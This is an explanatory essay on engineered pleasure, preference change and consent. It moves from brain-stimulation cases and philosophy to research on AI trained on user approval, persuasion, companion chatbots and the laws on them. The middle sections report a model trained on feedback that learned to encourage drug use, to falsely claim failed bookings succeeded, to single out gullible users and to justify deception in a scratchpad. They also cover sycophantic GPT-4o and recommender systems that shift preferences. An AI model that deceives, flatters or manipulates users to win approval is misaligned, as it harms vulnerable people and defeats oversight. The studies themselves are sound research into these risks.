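| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy nearly got out of control and his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which made him about as happy and as anxious as most people and drained the $5,000 battery more slowly. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn it up. He said he felt fine but wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

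Synofzik refused. He told the patient that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that people's moods need room to vary, so that good events can feel good. The man gave in and agreed to come for check-ups, but he soon stopped coming, and the clinic lost track of him.

Synofzik and two colleagues defended the decision in a 2012 article called "How Happy Is Too Happy?". They wrote that doctors have no duty to go beyond a therapeutic setting just because a patient asks, just as patients don't set their own pacemakers. They objected to a higher setting for this patient because nobody had shown that it would benefit him, and the costs were high. The system cost about $20,000, the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000, and the battery had to be replaced every three to five years. They didn't think it was necessarily wrong to raise someone's happiness this way.

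Frank replies that few people understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The objection about cost also has less force here than it would for a healthy customer, since this man already had the implant and was asking someone to turn a dial. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, gives a stronger reason for caution. She told Frank that her job was to bring patients from minus 10 to 0 and that the rest was up to them. She expects patients to demand more and more current if doctors stimulate the reward system. The 1986 case is an example of what she fears. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who does stimulate the reward system in depressed patients, told Frank that he had never seen them become manic. The worst effect he had seen from too much current was a tingling, like the feeling of having drunk too much coffee.

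Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a similar case. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her stimulation although it hadn't reduced her symptoms, so happiness may have been all that the treatment achieved.

By ordinary standards the German patient's request was a good one, because he had felt the higher settings, he asked a day later at a setting where his mood was normal, and the change was small and reversible. Synofzik could still refuse, since consent permits a doctor to do something but doesn't oblige him to. But if the worry was a lack of evidence, they could have tried a slightly higher voltage for two weeks, with a fixed date for turning it back. On that date, however, the man might have objected to going back, and someone would have had to decide how much his new wish counted.

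### Before and after

Suppose a person rates ordinary life 7 out of 10 and life with the lotus 2. After eating the lotus, they rate ordinary life 1 and life with the lotus 10. The other two rows of the table describe changes that most people welcome. In one, a student who would rather play computer games than study literature comes to love literature at university. In the other, a drinker sees nothing wrong with his drinking until his family gets him into treatment.

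| Change | Old life, rated before | New life, rated before | Old life, rated after | New life, rated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Recovery | 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

An AI might test each change by asking whether the person would approve of it afterwards. All three changes pass this test. The lotus passes most easily, with a gap of 9 points, because it makes people prefer it. Any lotus that works will therefore pass.

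Asking only the earlier self would stop the lotus, but the student would also never open a novel and the drinker would go on drinking. The size of the gaps between the ratings doesn't separate these cases either, since a very good education might change someone as much as a weak lotus. Any difference between them must therefore lie in something the ratings leave out.

### Sour grapes

The answer may depend partly on how the new preference came about. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's taste adjusts, without his noticing, to what he can get, so his contentment is weak evidence that he is well off. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their own desires, as someone might train himself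 to enjoy inexpensive pleasures.

The idea applies well to people who turn to an engineered pleasure because nothing else is available. A lonely man who has only a chatbot to talk to may decide that friends were never worth the trouble. It applies less well to the lotus-eaters, who gave up on home even though their ships were waiting on the beach.

Elster's contrast between what happens unnoticed and what people do on purpose may be more useful. Franklin and colleagues describe a version of it by the philosopher Ben Colburn, who thinks hidden processes undermine autonomy because they prevent people from correctly understanding why they have the resulting preferences. On this account, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and character planning are fine. But a lotus need not work through a hidden process. A seller could print its effects on the label, and everyone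 who ate it could afterwards explain exactly why they no longer wanted to go home. The test also casts doubt on many preferences that seem harmless, since most people don't know how they came to love their own town or their mother's cooking.

### Becoming someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made in the usual way, by imagining the outcomes and picking the best. In her example, someone offers to make you a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that it is marvellous and that you can't understand until you try. You don't know what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would also change what you care about. She thinks having a first child is similar. She suggests that people can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to find out what the new life is like and who they would become.

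Paul's argument explains why it is hard to give informed consent to the lotus, even with a full warning label. The vampires' enthusiasm is also worth little as testimony, for the same reason as the lotus-eaters'. But her own solution doesn't protect anyone, because it lets a curious sailor eat the fruit and a cautious one refuse, and doesn't distinguish the lotus from parenthood. People can also sometimes turn down an experience without knowing what it is like. A woman who cares more about her daughter than anything else can refuse a drug that would make her forget the child, however it feels.

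Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats the decision more like one a group has to make. A person's past, present and future selves each value things differently, and he proposes giving each a weight and combining their values. In the lotus case, let the earlier self have weight w and the later self 1 − w. The earlier self rates life with the lotus 2 and the later self rates it 10, so eating the lotus scores 2w + 10(1 − w), which is 10 − 8w. If the person refuses, their tastes stay as they are and both selves rate ordinary life 7, so refusing scores 7. Eating the lotus therefore scores higher if w is less than 3/8.

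With equal weights, the lotus scores 6 and loses. If each self instead counts in proportion to the years it lasts, a woman of 20 who expects to live to 80 gives her earlier self a weight of one quarter. The lotus then scores 8, so she should eat it. A woman of 50 who also expects to live to 80 gives her earlier self five eighths, so the lotus scores 5 and she should not eat it. It would be odd if the lotus were wise at 20 and a mistake at 50, and the ratings don't determine which weights to use. She could give less weight to a later self who shares few of her present values. That would count against eating the lotus, but it would also count against recovery for a man whose whole life is drinking.

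The arithmetic also assumes that a 10 means the same to both selves. A drug that made people give higher ratings without making them happier would score as well as one that did make them happier.

### Tied to the mast

People who expect their wishes to change can bind themselves in advance. Later in the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs to be let go. Some psychiatric patients make similar arrangements. A woman with bipolar disorder might sign an instruction while she is well, asking doctors to treat her during her next manic episode even if she refuses.

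These arrangements work because the altered state ends. Once the ship passes the island or the episode subsides, the person who gave the instruction can judge whether it was a good idea. A permanent lotus doesn't allow this, because its effects never end. If a man signs up for a year on condition that someone removes him afterwards, he may plead to stay when the year is over. Removing him follows his instruction but overrides the only wish he then has, and he may never come to agree with being removed.

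People could also bind themselves to continue an engineered pleasure. A company could ask customers to sign an agreement telling it to ignore any later request to stop. Such an agreement would be as clear as Odysseus's order, so binding oneself isn't enough to show that the earlier wish deserves priority. It also matters who controls the restraint. The woman in the 1986 report tried several times to limit her use of the device, but she got it back whenever she demanded it.

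### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues suggest looking at meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. Another example is one of the paper's two authors, who dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. If a recommender system gradually got him to like mushrooms, he would welcome the change, so a ban on all such influence would go too far.

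Meta-preferences distinguish the earlier cases better than the ratings do. A drinker may love drinking but wish he didn't, and a student may find poetry dull but hope to come to enjoy it. A sailor who wants to go home usually wants to keep wanting that. But the drinker in the table had no wish to change, so this approach would let him keep drinking. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. Otherwise, an AI could remove a man's ambition because he faintly wished he were less ambitious.

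They also consider preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's wants change. Someone might be glad to come to love opera by listening to it but furious if an implant created that love overnight. On their account, a permissible change would use methods the person accepts, serve the person's interests and help with the person's own goals, while manipulation would not.

To apply this, Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system tell users how a recommendation would change their preferences and ask their permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. They admit that this wouldn't end manipulation, because the system could change users' meta-preferences first. For example, it might spend a few months showing a man stories about how exhausting ambition is. Once he wished he were easier to please, it could offer to change him, and he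 would sincerely agree.

The definitions are also circular. Ashton and Franklin say that manipulation, unlike self-development, happens without the person's permission, but permission counts as consent only if nobody manipulated the person into giving it. We therefore cannot tell whether the man's yes was valid without already knowing whether those months of stories were manipulation. Both papers also define preference broadly, to include any mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. That definition leaves unclear how to treat the cocaine users, who felt no liking or preference but kept pressing the button.

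### What would make a yes credible

No single test separates the lotus from education, but some conditions would make a person's agreement more believable. First, whoever asks for consent should say how the person's wants will change. Koivuniemi and Otto describe a man who received brain stimulation for anxiety. His anxiety didn't improve, but he became much less dependent on alcohol. They argue that his doctors needed fresh consent to go on treating his drinking, since he had agreed only to treatment for anxiety. By the same standard, agreeing to feel happier isn't agreeing to lose interest in one's friends. This isn't enough where Paul's argument applies, because people can know that they will stop caring about something and still not grasp what that involves. The offer itself might also put pressure on a patient in some limited circumstances, as Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015) warn in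 *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*.

The person must also have a real exit, which means being able to stop and having something to go back to. Someone who has given up a job and a flat to live in a virtual world is barely free to leave, so an honest provider might keep both available for the length of a trial. But an exit can't make anyone want to use it, as with the woman with the electrode, who could turn her dial down at any moment.

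Patients could avoid this problem by reviewing their choice while unaffected, which is unusually easy with brain stimulation. When Mayberg's first patient felt the current, she described a sudden calm, like noticing the first shoots after a long winter. The calm disappeared as soon as the team switched the current off. A patient could therefore decide with the device off whether to have it on. But patients who are unaffected by the stimulation are sometimes ill. At 1 volt, the German patient rated his anxiety 8, and someone that anxious may agree to almost anything that would end it.

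Switching off an engineered pleasure may not remove its effects. Robinson and Berridge think that heightened wanting can persist for months or years, and that it depends heavily on the surroundings. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as the plane nears its destination. Someone who reviewed his decision in a clinic might likewise feel free of the lotus and honestly say so, then find that he wants it again when he gets home. A good review would therefore take place partly at home, after a long break.

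The reviewer should also ask about enjoyment separately from the wish to continue. If a man says that he gets little out of his companion app but can't imagine an evening without it, his answer raises a doubt that his hours of use would not reveal. But people can misjudge their own wanting, as the cocaine users did, and a good enough engineered pleasure would produce high scores on both questions.

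Finally, an independent reviewer should record the person's meta-preferences before the first dose and compare them with the later ones. This would reveal changes the system made during the trial, but not changes it had made over the years before. If the meta-preferences have changed, the reviewer still has to judge whether the person was corrupted or learned something.

Suppose a man uses a mood implant for a month, goes without it for six, spends most of that time in his own home, and then asks for it back. He says that he enjoyed it, that his life was still intact when he stopped, and that he still has the same idea of who he wants to be. His consent is at least as good as most people's consent to marriage or emigration. He can give it only because the implant came out. Someone offered a permanent implant has to decide from a description and from what people who already have one say.

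## Do AI systems trained to please change their users?

Hundreds of millions of people use software that learns from whether they click, stay or approve. Whether such software scores higher by serving people's tastes or by changing them depends largely on how much of their future behavior counts toward its score.

### A feed that forms a habit

Suppose a news feed earns one point per click. Neutral content averages 0.5 clicks a round. Habit-forming content averages 0.3 in each of the first three rounds, while the user doesn't yet care for it, and 0.9 in each later round. Clickbait averages 0.8 in the first round and 0.3 afterwards, because users stop trusting the headlines.

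| Total clicks after | Neutral | Habit-forming | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 rounds | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5 rounds | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 rounds | 5.0 | 7.2 | 3.5 |

The neutral feed gets more clicks than the habit-forming one in the first round, but it falls behind in the fifth, and over ten rounds it gets 5 clicks to the other's 7.2. A feed trained on ten-round totals will therefore learn to form the habit, provided that it shows the habit-forming content for long enough during training to get the later clicks. Nobody has to intend this, and the feed needs no concept of a habit. The total also doesn't measure whether the user enjoys the later rounds, since people can want something without liking it.

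The horizon is the number of rounds that count toward a system's reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why no choice of horizon removes the problem. A longer horizon gives a system time for influence that takes many steps or is slow to take effect. A short one leaves out long-term harms, which is why clickbait does best when only one round counts. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to move away from clickbait.

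In 2022 and 2023, simulations by Micah Carroll's group and others showed that a recommender system trained to maximise engagement could increase it by shifting users' preferences. The users were computer models, so the results describe the system's incentives but don't show how easily real people change.

### Whose preferences should the system serve?

Engineers usually describe such a system with a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). It tries to maximise the expected total reward over the horizon. The reward function never changes, which amounts to assuming that the user always wants the same things.

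Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed. They add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R(θ; s, a, s′), and the system's actions can change θ. The same event can then have a different score for each cognitive state, and the designer has to decide which scores to add up.

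In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he scores each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, an AI that adds up the scores Bob gives at each step breaks even after two steps and is 100 points ahead after three, so it will convert him even though he would have objected at the start.

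By their definition, a system influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it has this effect. They consider simple cases in which a person has two possible versions and can't return to the first after changing. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than any the unchanged person could get, they prove that a system maximising the sum of moment-by-moment rewards has an incentive to change her once the horizon is long enough. The feed meets this condition if the reader's habit is permanent, because the average reward is 0.9 with the habit and 0.5 without it.

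Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and may leave the later person miserable |
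| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can't help them do better than that, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still rewards clickbait |
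| Privileged reward | One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to pick that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | May allow nothing except inaction |

An AI that optimizes initial reward can still change people, although the objective looks safe because it ignores the wishes they develop later. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which a man named Derek longs to be a poet. An AI serving his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though becoming a poet would make him hate it.

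ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. It permits a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as the AI doing nothing. It then picks a permitted policy that no other permitted policy improves on for every version of the person. The other seven can all produce a policy that some version of the person would think worse than the AI doing nothing.

An AI that maximized final reward would give people the lotus, since anyone who has eaten it approves. An AI that followed ParetoUD would withhold it, but would also block the student's education and the drinker's recovery, as would a rule based only on the earlier self's preferences.

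Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model also has no direct way to record meta-preferences. They doubt that any formula will settle which preferences count, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose wishes change.

Developers usually train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, because people rate an answer only after it may have flattered or misled them.

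### What training on approval did to chatbots

Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users to see whether it would learn to exploit the ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, and had other language models play the users. In one setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot that he is tempted to take drugs and approves if it encourages him. In another, a chatbot tries to book a flight, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it.

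At first, the model behaved well in almost all the settings. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Tests on another family of models, the largest more than three times the size of the first model, gave similar results.

These users were easy targets because the researchers had designed them to reward bad behaviour. So Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users sensible and left only 2% "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model learned to recognise the 2% from cues in their descriptions, gave them harmful advice, and treated nearly everyone else properly.

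Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 users are gameable. A responsible answer pleases 80% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable ones, while a harmful answer pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable ones. Giving everyone the responsible answer would please 788 users, but giving the gameable users the harmful answer instead would raise the total to 802.

- If everyone gets the responsible answer, 784 + 4 = 788 people approve.
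- If everyone gets the harmful answer, 98 + 18 = 116 approve.
- If only the gameable users get the harmful answer, 784 + 18 = 802 approve.

Targeting gameable users earns an AI 14 more approvals per 1,000. This barely moves the average rating, so a company that watched only the average would probably not notice anything wrong. In the experiment, standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not detect the change when only 2% of users were gameable.

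Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of it. This did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on standard tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

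The experiment shows that training can find and exploit a weakness in user feedback. It provides less evidence about whether training changes people over time, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. With up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce much more harm. The results therefore resemble the clickbait in the feed example more than the habit.

A commercial chatbot has gone wrong in a similar way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The following month, the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had held back sycophancy, or telling people what they want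 to hear. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI made several changes at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. But the episode shows that a flattering model can pass a company's tests when one of them measures whether users are pleased. OpenAI was able to reverse the change within days because the flattery was obvious. A version that flattered only 2% of users would have been harder to detect.

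### Can a chatbot talk people round?

To get people to agree to something, an AI would have to be persuasive as well as pleasant. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting about it. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

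The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the groups of humans.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People were also poor at noticing false claims.

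In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Most of this wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated the policies a second time, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When people were offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI or a fundraiser gave no detectably larger share of it than the control group.

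The researchers had told the AI to persuade, so the results show what it can do when asked, not what it does by default. The effects were also much smaller than that of the imaginary persuader, which raised agreement from 10% to 95%. But a temporary effect can be enough to obtain consent. The people who gave away their bonus had already done so, even if they thought differently by September, and someone could sign up for a permanent implant on the afternoon of the conversation. A waiting period of months would remove much of this advantage, unless the AI kept talking to the person in the meantime. Nobody in these experiments had a continuing relationship with the AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

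### Liking it less and missing it more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had already used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

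The researchers took Llama-3.1-70B, a mid-sized model, and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting this pattern. The warmest joked, confided in people and claimed to have feelings, while the coldest was formal and distant. They randomly assigned each participant a version and a subject, either personal and emotional topics or British politics. They also randomized whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

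The trial measured liking and wanting separately. For liking, people rated how engaging and likeable they found the model after each conversation, from 0 to 100. For wanting, they reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. At the end of the trial, they also said whether they intended to seek AI companionship in future.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points because they had grown slightly tired of the warm versions and fonder of the cold ones. Over the same month, however, sadness at parting rose in every group. It rose faster with warmer models, and was on average 6 points higher for the warm versions than for the cold ones. People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards, a difference that did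 not appear after a single conversation.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell.

| Pattern over the month | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 13.8% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

They see the pattern in the bottom row as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 if those people also talked about emotional matters instead of politics. These comparisons are more informative than the 23% itself, because people's ratings fluctuate anyway and some would land in each row by chance.

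Sadness at parting is also an imperfect measure of wanting, which people may not notice in themselves. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and a little sadness is normal when something ends. The researchers set the number of sessions in advance, so nobody could show increased wanting by coming back more often.

The study included one test of behaviour. At the end, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones. The evidence that liking and wanting change separately is therefore reasonably good from people's reports, but weaker from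 their behaviour.

After the month, people who used the warm versions also saw their chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points on a 100-point scale. They became more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious, by about 5 points, though most still did not believe it. These changes are real, but they fall far short of the lotus-eater scenario, in which people forget their homes.

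### Loneliness and well-being

If AI companions make lonely people less lonely, that benefit may justify some attachment. Earlier studies have found that people felt less lonely after even short-term use, and one line of research suggests that chatbots can help prevent suicide. Longer trials offer weaker evidence of benefit, but they don't show widespread harm either.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of these trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

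Loneliness fell slightly over the month (coefficient −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4), and so did socialising with other people (−0.02 on a scale from 0 to 5). Every participant used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether chatbot use caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations.

The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable, though the effects were small. With time spent held equal, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who used text. People given the more expressive voice were the least dependent, which suggests that a more engaging chatbot does not always make people more dependent. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those free to choose their topics.

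People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This finding sounds most like the lotus-eater scenario, but the correlation doesn't show whether the chatbot caused these changes. Fang and colleagues accounted for people's initial loneliness but not for what happened to them during the month. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier at the end because of the breakup, though the chatbot could still have made things worse for him.

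Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health after four weeks between people who used the warm versions and people who used the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05). Social health, a measure of loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 standard deviations better among those who used the warm versions, which could easily be chance. The warm versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

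People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the group that had only one conversation, the politics group improved and the emotional group stayed about the same. The researchers didn't randomise that comparison, so it only suggests that people in the emotional group missed an improvement and weren't directly harmed.

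The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversations with a chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that they were associated with less emotional dependence, while Kirk and colleagues found that they raised people's reliance on the AI by almost 9 points. The two teams asked different questions and used different comparisons, so both results may be right. Neither result shows that talking to a chatbot about one's feelings is simply good or bad.

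Averages may also hide harm to the people most at risk. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the conversations with the strongest signs of emotion. A trial of ordinary adults contains few such people. If 1% of users become badly dependent, a trial of 981 people would include about ten, and they would barely change the average.

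### What people approve of in ordinary conversations

Records of ordinary use include these rarer cases but can't establish what caused them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team had Claude models read and classify the conversations to protect users' privacy.

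The researchers looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: distorting her beliefs about reality, replacing her value judgements with the AI's, or leading her to act against her own values. They mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to do this, because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values or does afterwards.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

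In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed that they were the target of elaborate plots or that they were prophets. In others, it wrote romantic messages for people to send word for word. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had come to hold or act on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some people sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret and went on believing it.

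These figures could be too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard for agreement when there are only four levels.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher. Training on such ratings or scores could therefore reward answers that leave people with less control of their lives.

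People choose whether to rate a conversation, and they usually do so before they know how things will turn out. Someone may give a drafted message a thumbs-up and regret sending it the next day. People may also sincerely want to hand over some decisions, a possibility Sharma and colleagues take seriously. A man who asks what to text his girlfriend hasn't lost his autonomy just because he likes the answer. In most of the conversations Sharma and colleagues flagged, users had asked for a verdict or a script themselves.

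The potential for disempowerment in the rated conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models appeared at about that time, but the rise could also have happened because different people started giving ratings or because users came to trust AI more. The trend is worth investigating, but it doesn't establish that newer models influence people more.

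### How far this is from the lotus

Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and participants averaged 5.3 minutes. Even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. If ChatGPT were irresistible, people would have used it for longer. But daily tasks for a study may be a poor test of temptation, and the paper cites figures suggesting that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants such as ChatGPT.

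Kirk and colleagues found that people liked a moderately warm model most, felt most attached to it and most wanted its companionship in future. The warmest version put people off, perhaps because it claimed experiences that no machine could have had. This counts against the idea that people are always more drawn to a more affectionate AI, as Baerends's gulls were to larger eggs.

It offers users little protection, though, because a company that wanted to hold their attention would aim for the most appealing level, not the maximum. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about halfway between the unaltered Llama and the version that people became most attached to. That trend could come from training on approval or from designers who prefer a friendly product.

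None of these studies tests whether training an AI on people's approval changes real users. Williams and colleagues trained a model on approval from simulated users. Kirk and colleagues studied real people, but set the model's warmth themselves. Researchers could test this more directly by training one chatbot on its own users' ratings over several months and another on something else, such as experts' judgements of accuracy. They would then compare what the two groups of users wanted, enjoyed and did, including after the chatbots were taken away. If the first group became easier to please and less interested in their old plans, that would be much stronger evidence for the habit-forming feed.

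The evidence for an AI that changes people out of kindness is even weaker. Williams and colleagues let their trained therapy model reason in a private scratchpad before answering. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often it was willing to deceive people for their own supposed good. This paternalistic reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answers, and the training had rewarded approval whether or not the advice helped anyone. When the researchers gave the model two copies of the same user, one gullible and one independent, it reserved the harmful advice for the gullible one, whom a kindly adviser would have treated with more care.

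## Can people be protected without overruling them?

Suppose a healthy man of forty reads an honest description of an engineered pleasure. He understands that he will probably lose interest in most other things, and he wants it anyway. A law that forbids it overrules him for his own good. If the law allows it, he may soon want nothing else, and his right to stop will be of little use. Odysseus forced men back to the ship after they had eaten the lotus, but lawmakers have to decide for millions of people who haven't tried the pleasure, without knowing which of them it would harm.

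If 40 of every 1,000 adults who took up an AI companion dropped their friends for it (an invented figure), a ban would protect those 40 by overruling the other 960. A warning would take the 960 a few seconds to read and might do nothing for the 40. Lawmakers can also restrict what sellers do instead of what users may have, just as a law against spiking drinks leaves people free to drink.

### What the laws do

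The main rules differ in whether they inform people, limit how a service works or forbid something outright, and in whether they apply to adults.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | For adults | For minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | Informs; forbids manipulation and inducing dependence | Also forbids virtual partners and relatives |
| New York, Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | Informs | Informs |
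| New York, Article 48 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Limits features until the user passes an age check | Forbids twelve features |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Informs | Informs more often; limits sexual content |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Forbids harmful manipulation | Also forbids exploiting their age |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Nothing | Would forbid designs likely to create dependence |

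China's rules do the most for adults. They cover services that provide continuing emotional contact by imitating a person's character and way of talking. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, lists what providers owe users of any age. Providers may not aim to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users to watch the time. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them.

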